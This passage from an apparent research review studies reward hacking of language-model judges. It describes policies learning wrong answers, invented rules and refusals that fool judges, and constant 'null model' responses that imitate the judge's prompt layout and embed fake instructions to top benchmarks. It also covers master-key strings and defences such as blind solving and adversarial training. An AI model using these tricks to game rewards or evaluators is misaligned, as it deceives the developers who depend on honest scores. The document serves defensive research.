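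Exploits also transfer from Gemma to Qwen. Zhou had Qwen3-4B grade the answers from three of the runs in which Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts. Before Gemma's training, Qwen accepted 34.5% of its wrong answers. It accepted 61.7% and 63.8% after the two runs with inflated acceptance, and 31.0% after the run without inflation. Qwen's errors rose only when Gemma had learned to exploit its own judging, so it is unlikely that training in general made the answers look better to Qwen.

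### Shared errors in judging code

Zhou also had other judges grade programs from Qwen3-1.7B, which had not trained on any judge's verdicts. The results therefore show which mistakes the judges shared from the start. Up to 12.5% of the judges' outputs hit a length limit and counted as rejections, which suggests that the judges wrote out some reasoning.

Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs, Gemma-3-12B accepted 60.0%, and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong program about

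0.445 × 0.600 × 0.257 ≈ 6.9%

of the time. They did so 16.4% of the time, or 2.4 times as often. The sample was small, with about 70 wrong programs in each of three rounds, but the three judges clearly tended to miss the same bugs. A policy trained against one of them could therefore find programs that the others would accept without having to learn anything new about those judges.

The Llama judge was not useful here because its verdicts depended almost entirely on the prompt. It accepted no wrong programs and only 10% of the correct ones with a strict prompt, but 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones with a more balanced prompt.

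Prompt wording mattered in the same way when each judge picked the best of 16 programs per problem. Under the strict prompt, Llama accepted its picks 10.6 percentage points less often than they passed the tests. Under a lenient prompt, it accepted them 72.2 points more often than they passed. Gemma accepted its picks too often under both prompts, by 52.2 points under the strict one and 63.7 under the lenient one. Whether an exploit seems to transfer can therefore depend on the wording of the second judge's prompt, and a low acceptance rate may only mean that the judge rejects nearly everything.

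### Constant responses that topped the leaderboards

Researchers had shown that automatic benchmarks were easy to fool well before anyone trained a policy to do it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", which give the same response to every prompt. A person would see at once that this response answers nothing, yet null models matched or beat the best verified scores on three popular benchmarks.

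| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge is told to output | Best verified score at the time | Null model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | choice of the better response only | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | own answer, explanation, verdict | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | short explanation, score from 1 to 10 | 8.96 | 9.55 |

GPT-4-1106-Preview was the judge on all three benchmarks. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, which favored the null model because its response was short. Without the adjustment, its win rate was 76.9%.

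Zheng and colleagues first had ChatGPT write responses that praised themselves or told the judge to choose them, but these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Their successful response copied the layout of the judge's prompt. It appeared to end the section containing the candidate responses and then started a new one, in which the instruction was "Output nothing" and the responses were empty. If the judge treated this fake section as the real task, both candidates seemed equally good, and the judge tended to choose the one listed first. The researchers wrote the response so that it also worked when the order was reversed.

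This response alone had a 76.8% win rate on AlpacaEval. Cruder imitations of the layout had win rates of 38.8% and 16.9%. The researchers raised the 76.8% to 86.5% by adding a string of mostly meaningless text, which they found by changing one token at a time and keeping the changes that improved GPT-4's verdict. They used only 10 public instructions for this search and none from AlpacaEval, so keeping a benchmark's prompts secret would not have stopped them.

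On Arena-Hard-Auto, the null response also included an instruction for the judge to skip its own answer and its explanation. On MT-Bench, the instruction was to begin with the rating. These results show that an instruction to write a rationale can fail if a response contains a contrary one. GPT-4 may not have explained anything, so the results don't show that a judge can be fooled after explaining itself.

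Zheng and colleagues call their responses transferable because they work on new prompts, but the responses transferred poorly to other judges. The handwritten response had a win rate of 76.8% with GPT-4 as the judge and 13.5% with GPT-3.5, and the version with the added string fell from 86.5% to 0.4%. The handwritten response also won at most 2.9% with each of four open-weight judges from the Llama 3, Mistral and SOLAR families. When the researchers searched for a new string for each of these four judges, the win rates rose to between 95% and 99.9%.

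### What has changed in the benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tried several defenses. The attack imitates the judge's prompt, but keeping the exact prompt secret didn't prevent it. A string optimized on four rewritten versions of the AlpacaEval prompt still had a 92.1% win rate with the official prompt when Llama 3 8B was the judge. A filter for unusual text didn't catch the handwritten response. Reminding GPT-4 to prioritize the first instruction lowered that response's win rate only from 76.8% to 62.5%. Randomly inserting or swapping characters stopped the attack almost completely, but swapping even 1.25% of the characters also reduced the win rate of GPT-4o's ordinary responses to nearly zero.

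AlpacaEval seems to have dealt with the attack by labeling it. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the software vendor Klu, the null model is still the highest entry overall, but it is marked as adversarial. Such a label warns readers about a known cheat, but doesn't help if a policy discovers a similar trick during training and its developers submit it in good faith.

Arena-Hard has changed more. The 2024 version used GPT-4-1106-Preview as the judge and an early GPT-4 as the baseline. Version 2 has newer judges, stronger baselines and a separate set of creative writing prompts. But its instructions to the judge for hard prompts are essentially the same as in 2024, and they contain no warning about text that imitates the prompt or adds requirements. The policies trained by Liu and colleagues scored highly on version 2.

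Both benchmarks are still in use. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, from July 2026, reports results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2.0, and its second judge was GPT-4.1, the model that the Llama policies had fooled. For exploits as blatant as an invented policy, reading a few dozen responses is a better check than adding another benchmark. Reading would be less useful for Zhou's wrong answers, which look like ordinary solutions unless the reader checks the arithmetic.

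### Why some exploits transfer and others don't

Zhou's explanation is that judges without a reference answer all respond to how plausible an answer looks. In this model, judge i accepts a wrong answer with probability qᵢ(s), where s is the answer's plausibility and qᵢ never falls as s rises. If training against one judge raises s, the other judges should also accept wrong answers more often.

This fits the re-scoring results well. After training, Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted the policy's wrong answer in 255 cases where they had not all accepted its earlier answer. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. The judges' verdicts on wrong answers were also positively correlated, at 0.29 to 0.38, but the correlation accounts for little of the overlap. All three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, and their individual acceptance rates alone would predict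 about 497.

The Llama judge is harder to explain this way. If training had simply made the policy's answers look more plausible, Llama should have accepted more of the correct answers as well, but it accepted fewer. A bigger problem is that the gold score fell when Liu and colleagues trained policies against score-only judges. If every judge responded to the same kind of plausibility, the score should have risen.

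Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, explains that difference better. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, using the gold judge's scores but not its reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, the undistilled judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well as the distilled one did (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But policies trained against the undistilled judge earned high rewards only from that judge, and the gold judge rated them poorly.

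A 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics written by the gold judge but output only a score had even higher agreement, at 89.7. Policies trained against it failed with the gold judge in the same way, so agreement on ordinary responses didn't predict whether an exploit would transfer. Learning to imitate the gold judge's reasoning apparently gave the small judge some of the same weaknesses, such as accepting an invented policy as real.

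Distilling a large judge into a small one is an obvious way for developers to make training cheaper. If they then use the large judge to check the policy, it is especially likely to share the small one's flaws.

Distillation from gpt-oss-120b doesn't explain why the exploits worked on GPT-4.1, since the small judges weren't distilled from that model. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 on similar data. The preference leakage experiments described earlier make this plausible, since they showed that a model can pick up another model's style by learning from its outputs. Qwen, Llama and Gemma probably share a lot of training text too, which could lead them to rate similar solutions highly. But neither Zhou nor Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training data, so there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

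Zheng and colleagues suggest that transfer also depends on how well a judge follows instructions. Their handwritten response works only if the judge obeys a fake instruction, and they think it failed on the Llama 3 judges because those models follow instructions less well than GPT-4. GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake when it graded the video script by requirements that the policy had invented. If they are right, stronger judges could be more vulnerable to such tricks unless their developers teach them to ignore instructions inside a response. Such training can fail, as it did with gpt-oss-120b.

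These explanations could all be partly true, since the exploits differ. A neat solution with an arithmetic mistake can fool any judge that doesn't redo the calculation. An invented policy works on judges that take claims about rules at face value. There is little reason to expect a meaningless string tuned to GPT-4 to work on other models, which fits its drop to 0.4% with GPT-3.5.

Researchers could test the role of training data by fine-tuning three copies of one model as judges, the first two on the same graded responses and the third on different responses of similar quality. They would then train a policy against the first judge and compare how much the false-positive rates of the other two rose. If the second judge's rate rose much more than the third's, shared grading data would be a likely cause. All three judges would still share their original training, so testing its role would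 require a second experiment with models from different developers.

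## Whether writing a rationale makes a judge harder to fool

A judge can still be fooled when it writes a rationale. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both wrote out their reasoning before they approved the Llama policies' exploits. A rationale could still help on average, because a judge that writes before it decides has a chance to redo a calculation, as the generative judge did with the Netflix problem, or to notice that a response contains no answer.

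The argument against is that the judge writes its rationale with the response in front of it. If q is the question, y the response and z the rationale, the probability of a "Yes" is

P(Yes | q, y) = Σ_z P(z | q, y) · P(Yes | q, y, z)

A rationale z helps because P(Yes | q, y, z) should be low once z names a real error. But the response y also influences P(z | q, y), the probability that the judge writes that rationale. The small judge that read a lone "{" as {0.3} made its mistake while writing the rationale, and Hwang and colleagues saw persuasive sentences carry over into the judge's justification.

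### Master keys with and without reasoning

Zhang and colleagues found that written reasoning, averaged over many samples, helps a reference-free judge grade ordinary solutions. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a similar method protects reference-based judges from master keys. They told four judges to explain their comparison step by step before writing YES or NO, sampled five judgments for each response, and took the majority verdict. The table shows average false-positive rates over the ten keys, in percent, for this method and for the same judges giving only a verdict.

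| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 79.1 → 77.9 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 85.6 → 42.5 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 38.1 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 66.2 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 30.8 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 34.5 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 |
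| Average | 66.8 → 50.9 | 12.6 → 40.4 | 80.6 → 69.4 | 76.9 → 41.5 |

Reasoning and voting lowered the average rate across keys for every judge except Qwen2.5-7B, which had been by far the safest of the four. But the highest rate for any single key matters more in training, and by that measure none of the four would be safe to train against. That rate rose for three judges: from 90.9% to 97.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, from 31.0% to 91.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 95.1% to 97.0% for Llama 3 70B.

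Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject, and they don't offer a cause. Their mathematics results suggest that reasoning may give smaller judges room to solve the problem themselves, as they hypothesize large judges do. With reasoning, every judge accepted the keys most often on grade-school problems (GSM8K), less often on MATH and least often on AIME. Without it, Llama 3 70B showed the opposite pattern and Llama 3 8B showed almost no pattern. The order with reasoning fits this explanation, because even a 7-billion-parameter model with room to work can solve most GSM8K problems but few AIME problems.

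If that is right, the judge often reasoned soundly but answered the wrong question. This would also help explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted so few empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' tests, where it could reason but wasn't shown the question. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, for instance by counting how many rationales contain a full solution.

The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, but voting probably contributed little. If a judge accepts a response with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, a majority of five accepts it with probability

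10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A judge that accepts 70% of the time on a given question accepts 84% of the time after voting, and one that accepts 30% of the time accepts 16%. Voting therefore reduces errors that the judge makes less than half the time and increases those it makes more than half the time. Zhao and colleagues also sampled at a low temperature (0.2), so the five judgments were probably very similar.

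### Policies trained against judges that reason

Testing a judge on fixed strings can't show how well it holds up while a policy adapts to it. Liu and colleagues compared score-only and reasoning judges by training policies against each kind. The judges were the small Qwen3 models they had fine-tuned on scores from their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b.

The score-only judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained policies from three different starting models against them. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but by the end of training the gold judge's scores had fallen badly for all of them. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, the researchers also tried four strengths of penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the pattern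 stayed the same.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising until the end of training, though the Llama policy's scores rose because its refusals fooled the gold judge too. So reasoning kept the small judges' verdicts close to the gold judge's, even where the gold judge was wrong, which is not the same as making them hard to fool.

The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, gives somewhat better evidence of a benefit. Policies trained against it eventually lost gold score, but they peaked higher and lost less than policies trained against a score-only judge of the same size. Some of the gain before the peak may have been real improvement, but it's hard to say how much, because language models did every check on these policies apart from the researchers' own reading.

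### Which reasoning judges held up

Reasoning alone did not make the judges harder to fool. Liu and colleagues varied how the judges learned to reason and how much the judges wrote. In this table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on ordinary responses, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Reasons before scoring? | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | no | 87.8 | fell |
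| 14B, with rubrics from the gold judge | no | 89.7 | fell |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | yes | 85.1 | never became high |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | yes | 86.0 | never became high |
| 8B, short gold reasoning (about 43 tokens) | yes | 79.9 | fell more than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium gold reasoning (about 200 tokens) | yes | 86.0 | better, but below the long version on average |
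| 4B, long gold reasoning | yes | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, long gold reasoning (about 982 tokens) | yes | 89.3 | kept rising |

The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote reasoning too, and policies exploited them much as they exploited the score-only judges. Their training reward was

(81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ the judge's own. A judge that is two points off earns 77/81, or about 0.95, whatever it wrote beforehand. Nothing in this reward teaches the judge to check a response properly. The other reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning word by word, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this closer supervision may be critical.

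The experiment can't separate this benefit from the blind spots that imitation seems to have passed on, because gpt-oss-120b both supplied the reasoning the judges imitated and graded the policies. If people or a judge from an unrelated model family had graded the policies from each row of the table, the results would show whether imitating that reasoning made the judges more careful or only more like gpt-oss-120b.

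The comparison of reasoning lengths is fairly well controlled. The researchers generated the gold judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. For the shorter versions, they kept only the examples where its decision matched the high-effort one, so the judges learned from labels of the same quality but reasoning of different lengths. Policies won high rewards from the low-effort judge sooner than from the medium-effort one. The low-effort reasoning was 43 tokens, or about two sentences, which is enough to state an impression of a response but not to check its details. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples (125,000, against about 165,000 for the others), which may explain part of its weakness.

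Rubrics did surprisingly little to prevent exploitation. The gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt without seeing the response, so the response couldn't influence the list. For a 14-billion-parameter judge without fine-tuning, the list raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. But the judge still went straight from the list to a score without writing down whether the response met each criterion, so policies exploited it as before.

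Liu and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B, without fine-tuning, as a reasoning judge. The rewards it gave rose quickly, but the gold scores improved only slightly. A developer who only turns on a model's thinking mode will probably see results closer to these than to the rising gold-score curves.

### Why agreement scores were a poor guide

Agreement did not show which judges were harder to fool. For example, the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone had nearly the same agreement (85.99) as the 4-billion-parameter judge whose policies' scores kept rising (85.94).

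The test set had 738 responses, drawn from the same source as the judges' training data. If an exploit appeared in one of every 10,000 ordinary responses, the test set would have about a 7% chance of containing even one example. The longest training runs lasted 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024, which comes to at least 1.2 million responses. Over that many responses, a policy would produce the exploit about 120 times even if training never made it more common, and training does make it more common each time the judge approves it. This is also why exposure predicted exploits better than accuracy did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

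An agreement score also falls by the same amount whether a judge rates a response three points too high or three points too low, but a policy can exploit only the ratings that are too high. Two judges with the same agreement score can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit.

Fine-tuning made the problem worse in one respect by bringing the test results of the score-only and reasoning judges much closer together. The pairwise judges showed the same pattern. After fine-tuning, the judge without reasoning picked the gold judge's choice 90.0% of the time, and the judge with reasoning did so 94.8% of the time. The policy trained against the judge without reasoning exploited it and got worse gold results, while the policy trained against the reasoning judge kept its gold results high, again through exploits.

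### Making the judge answer first

If the trouble is that the response shapes the rationale, the judge needs to write something the response can't shape. Zhou tried this on the self-trained Qwen3-4B policy's wrong answers, with Qwen3-4B as the judge and 128 grade-school problems.

The ordinary judge accepted 89% of those wrong answers, even though it had already been instructed to solve the problem independently. Zhou then told the judge more explicitly to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain, but the false-positive rate was still 71.9%.

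In the commit-first version, the judge could still see the policy's answer but had to give its own first, on a line starting "My answer:". The policy's answer passed only if the two matched. The false-positive rate dropped to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted in the whole sample, and the judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. A Llama-3.1-8B judge improved similarly. The gap between the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 0.08 to 0.91, and its false-positive rate was 0.035.

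Zhou attributes the difference to whether the judge commits to an answer before using the policy's. That may not be the only cause.

The ordinary judge gave its score before its explanation, with a limit of 256 tokens. If the stricter prompt kept that format, as Zhou's description suggests, the judge was told to solve the problem but had nowhere to write the solution before giving its score. The commit-first version had the judge write its own answer first, and it also based the verdict on whether two answers matched instead of letting the judge choose a score. A version in which the judge wrote its own answer first and then chose a score freely would show how much each change contributed.

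### A ceiling on false positives

The matching rule puts a limit on how often the judge can be fooled. To accept a wrong answer, the judge must have written that same wrong answer itself. This can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes, so

FPR ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou puts s at 0.93, which gives a ceiling of 0.07. The measured 0.012 is well below it because the judge and the policy have to make the same mistake, and most problems can go wrong in many ways.

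The inequality holds even if the judge sees the policy's answer, as long as s is measured under the same conditions. Independence also prevents the policy from lowering s. If a persuasive response can change the answer the judge writes on its "My answer:" line, s falls and the ceiling rises.

Zhou also uses the ceiling to detect this kind of influence. The judge with the stricter prompt exceeded it by 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649. If that judge really solved the problem and then compared answers, its solutions must have depended on the answers it was shown, and Zhou derives a minimum for how much:

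I ≥ 2 × 0.649² ≈ 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits

Here I is the mutual information between the judge's own answer and the policy's, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The calculation applies only if the judge worked out an answer. The judge gave a score and may never have done so, in which case the high false-positive rate shows carelessness.

### Solving the problem blind

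Hiding the response from the judge is the safest way to keep it from influencing the judge's answer. In Zhou's blind-solving version, the judge sees only the question, solves it, and accepts the policy's answer if the two match. On all 1,319 test questions, Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of the policy's wrong answers before self-training and 1.0% after, along with 97% of the correct ones. When the same model scored the answers directly, its false-positive rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6%.

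Zhou then used blind solving as the training reward and left the rest of the self-training procedure unchanged. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate was 1.0%. This reward stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same. Even the exact-match control had barely improved accuracy.

Gemma-3-12B gave similar results with Qwen3-4B as the blind solver. In three runs, the share of answers that passed stayed within one question of the true accuracy. On two of the runs in which Gemma had learned to exploit its own judging, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it scored them directly, but only 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the problems blind. The blind solver could write up to 2,048 tokens, eight times the limit for Gemma's scoring judge, so extra computation may account for some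 of the protection.

A blind solver writes a reference answer, and the reward comes from comparing the response with that answer. One solution can serve for every response in a GRPO group, but the reward is only as good as the solver. When the solver is wrong, the comparison rejects correct answers and rewards answers that repeat the mistake. A policy could learn to predict those mistakes, particularly if it started from the same model as the solver, and Zhou notes that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

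### Tasks the judge can't solve

A ceiling of 1 − s offers little protection when s is low. A judge that solves 30% of the problems could in principle accept 70% of the wrong answers. Using a judge's overall accuracy for s may also understate the ceiling, because only the problems the policy fails matter here, and those are usually harder than average.

In Zhou's experiment, judges picked the best of 16 programs. They either scored the programs directly, sketched their own algorithm first, or wrote a complete program first. The table shows by how many percentage points each judge's approval of its picks exceeded the picks' true pass rate.

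| Qwen3 judge | Scores directly | Sketches an algorithm first | Writes a program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| 4B | not reported | 30.8 | not reported |
| 8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| 14B | not reported | 22.5 | 19.7 |

The smallest judge did worse when it committed to its own solution before judging. Most of its solutions were wrong, and the programs it judged were written by the same model, so it may often have accepted a faulty program because its own solution had the same fault.

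The 8-billion-parameter judge did better, but its excess was still 22.7 points. The excess had dropped to zero with a single program per problem, but choosing among 16 brought it back, because the judge still made some mistakes and the selection favored programs that benefited from them. The ceiling from the mathematics experiments doesn't apply to these results, because two correct programs can look entirely different and the judge has to decide for itself whether they are equivalent.

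Committing to an answer first is even harder for essays and advice, which have no single right answer. Arena-Hard's instruction to answer first failed in the screenshot example, where GPT-4.1 copied the policy's script and presented it as its own. Hiding the response until the judge had finished would have prevented the copying, but two good scripts, let alone two good essays, won't match word for word. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests instead, but leaves this to future work. The rubrics in Liu and colleagues' experiment were roughly that kind of commitment, and they didn't protect a judge that then gave only a score.

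### Rationales that leave out the real reason

Developers might also catch exploits by reading the rationales, but only if the rationales mention what produced the verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on judges that rationalize their verdicts, reviews earlier experiments in which language models used hidden cues to answer questions but often left them out of their written reasoning. Newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them.

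Those experiments were about answering questions, and there is little evidence about judges used in training. If judges behave similarly, a judge swayed by a confident closing sentence might cite the response's clarity in its rationale and never mention the sentence. A developer could check for this by deleting the sentence and having the judge grade the response again. If the verdict changes but the stated reasons don't, the rationale was a poor account of the decision.

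Another method in that literature is to cut the reasoning off early and ask for the answer. Applying this to a judge would show whether the verdict was already fixed after the first line. If it was, a longer rationale uses more compute and adds no protection.

### Verdicts that ignore the judge's own findings

Even a judge that writes down a problem may not act on it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that audits research projects stored in a structured format. The agent lists its findings, labels their severity, and scores the project from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The researchers planted five kinds of defect in each of 23 projects, including a claim recommending an approach that the project's own records marked as a dead end.

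The agent found all 23 of these contradictions and labeled 22 of them critical. Under its rubric, a project whose records contradict its claims should score 1, and one with boilerplate records should score 2. The agent gave a 3 or a 4 in those 22 cases.

No policy was trained on the scores in this audit. In a training loop, the same habit would be harmful because only the score becomes reward. A policy could keep making an error even if the judge correctly identified it every time. Similarly, the analyses from DeepSeek's proof judge improved while its scores became no more accurate.

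Liu, Pei and colleagues recommend calculating the scores from the list of findings instead of letting the agent choose them separately. For example, a rule could cap the score at 2 whenever the list contains a critical contradiction. Zhou's matching rule is similar for math problems, since the judge only supplies an answer and the rule determines the verdict.

A calculated score still depends on the judge finding the defect. The same agent caught only 5 of 23 planted experiments linked to nonexistent claims. The researchers think it missed the others because it worked through the claims one at a time and never listed the experiments separately. No scoring rule could have deducted points for the 18 it missed, and if such an agent supplied the reward, training would favor policies that put their errors where it doesn't check.

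## Training judges on examples of the exploits

A developer who knows which kinds of responses fool a judge can train the judge to reject them by adding similar responses, labeled as failures, to its training data. This method is called adversarial augmentation. Zhao and colleagues used it after their training run collapsed into near-empty answers, and called the resulting judges Master-RM. These judges compare a response with a reference answer and output YES or NO without a rationale.

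### How Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM

They started with the 160,000 graded examples released with *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. Each contains a question q, a reference answer a*, a response o written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and a verdict y from Qwen2.5-72B. They then added examples of their own:

1. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step.
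2. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and threw the rest away.
3. They labeled all 20,000 sentences NO.
4. They checked that none of the sentences matched the ten master keys, which they were saving for the test.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples, going through the data once.

One question asked about multiples and factors, using the example 36 ÷ 9 = 4. GPT-4o-mini's solution began, "To solve the question, we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors." This sentence is on topic but contains no answer, so NO is the right verdict.

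The training loss is

L = −Σ log P(y | q, o, a*)

where P is the probability the judge assigns to the correct verdict, and the sum covers all 180,000 examples. If the judge gives NO a probability of only 0.1 for the sentence above, that example adds about 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.99, it adds 0.01. Training therefore pushes the judge away from YES when a response only announces a solution.

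The method takes little work because nobody has to grade the new examples. It relies on the assumption that first sentences almost never contain the answer, which is reasonable for solutions written step by step.

### How much the extra examples added

The ordinary grading data also made the judge harder to fool, so Multi-sub RM, the judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, is a better comparison for Master-RM than its base model is. Multi-sub RM is the same 7-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on the original 160,000 examples alone. The false-positive rates below cover all ten keys and all five benchmarks.

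| | Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | Multi-sub RM (7B) | Master-RM (7B) | Master-RM (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average false-positive rate | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Highest single rate | 31.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Agreement with humans (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| VerifyBench accuracy | 89.1% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| VerifyBench-Hard accuracy | 80.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.8% |

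Most of the drop in the average came from ordinary grading data. The extra examples still helped lower the highest rate, which is more important in training. Nearly all of their benefit was on NaturalReasoning, where they cut the average from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the three math benchmarks, Multi-sub RM already accepted almost none of the exploits without them.

Master-RM also learned to reject exploits unlike its added training examples. Those examples were all full sentences, yet it accepted a blank space on 0.1% of NaturalReasoning questions, compared with 11.5% for the larger Multi-sub RM.

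The effect of the extra examples at 32 billion parameters is unknown, because Zhao and colleagues didn't train a judge of that size without them. The larger Master-RM was easier to fool than the smaller one. It accepted "Respuesta", the Spanish key, on 5.4% of NaturalReasoning questions, compared with 0.2% for Multi-sub RM.

The tests on ordinary responses show little sign that training on so many rejections made the judges too strict. The human comparison used 500 responses, so a difference between 0.91 and 0.90 is too small to be meaningful.

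Ordinary grading data doesn't always help as much as it did here. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge for accuracy, it accepted more junk than before, and their policy exploited it.

### Exploits that differ from the training examples

The ten test keys weren't in the training data, but six of them are openers or words for "Solution", so they closely resemble sentences that were. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues ran a harder test on the published 7-billion-parameter Master-RM, using a large pool of strings that had fooled other judges. They counted a question as broken if any string in the pool fooled the model.

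| Benchmark | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| MATH | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| GSM8K | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 2.5% | 2.3% |

Both judges did far better than general-purpose ones, most of which the pool could fool on more than 90% of questions. But Master-RM was hardly better than Multi-sub RM, so the 20,000 extra examples seem to have added little protection against other kinds of strings. When Li and colleagues attached the strings to wrong solutions instead of submitting them alone, neither judge accepted any of the solutions.

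Master-RM's resistance to most other exploits is unknown. Zhao and colleagues defer work on cues at the end of a response, such as reflection and self-verification. Nobody seems to have tested Master-RM on self-advocacy or on the convincing wrong answers that policies learn to write. The audit by Lyu and colleagues included claims of authority and promised proofs, but Master-RM was not among its seven judges.

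The reference answer should help Master-RM reject a well-written wrong solution, as should the wrong answers in its ordinary training data. But a policy in training would keep producing new wrong answers and repeat whatever the judge accepted. Zhao and colleagues never trained a policy against Master-RM. Their only reinforcement learning run used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, so their conclusion that developers can safely use Master-RM in training goes beyond their evidence.

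### Training a policy against a hardened judge

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their own judge, a Qwen3-30B model that output only a verdict, on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, labeled YES. The other half, labeled NO, were exploit strings, realistic wrong answers, and exploit strings placed inside plausible solutions.

They then repeated their earlier training runs with this judge. The half-billion-parameter policy had collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K with the original judge, but it never collapsed with the hardened one. On MATH, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, out of 8,000 responses.

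The hardened judge also nearly eliminated the exploit that the policies had relied on most, with accepted empty responses falling from 11,594 to 74 across both datasets. On MATH, by a rough automatic check, the policy answered correctly in 19.0% of its responses with the hardened judge and 15.4% with the original.

This is good evidence that adversarial augmentation can protect a training run from near-empty answers. But the policy was very small, and each run lasted only 500 steps. A stronger policy might have found an exploit the training examples didn't cover.

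### Variety matters more than quantity

Li and colleagues also varied the exploit strings used to train Omni-Judge, keeping the rest of the method the same. They used surface features to sort the strings into nine kinds, such as ordinary short text and imitations of chat formatting. The test strings came from other model families, and only the judge's verdict counted. Before this training, at least one test string worked on 30.4% of questions.

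| Strings used in training | Questions where a test string worked | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5, each of a different kind | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine kinds | 4.0% | 100% |
| 10, chosen because they worked most often | 98.2% | 100% |
| 20, from several kinds | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, mostly from two kinds | 99.9% | 100% |
| 265, sampled without balancing the kinds | 32.3% | 100% |
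| 265, with each kind shown equally often | 10.0% | 100% |

When trained on five strings, the judge became too strict and rejected about one in six correct answers. When trained on 50 poorly balanced strings, it became much easier to fool than with no such training. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety, which fits the large difference between the two sets of ten strings.

Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages may differ in another run. The problem also depends on the judge. In a repeat of the experiment with 5 to 50 strings on Multi-sub RM, the rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.0%.

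In another run, Li and colleagues trained Omni-Judge on the ten master keys and got a rate of 15.0%. They call this the Master-RM recipe, but Zhao and colleagues used those keys only for testing. The 15.0% therefore doesn't measure how well training on 20,000 varied first sentences would have protected Omni-Judge.

### An attacker that searches for exploits

Training a judge on a fixed set of examples can protect it only against exploits that resemble them. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, the policy exploited another in all four runs. A developer can respond by repeatedly searching for new exploits and retraining the judge on them.

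*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested training agents to find a reward model's weaknesses, then having users review the failures and adding them to the training data. It warned that this might need more data than developers could afford. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues introduced a version without human review, called Adv-RM. It uses scalar reward models, which don't write rationales.

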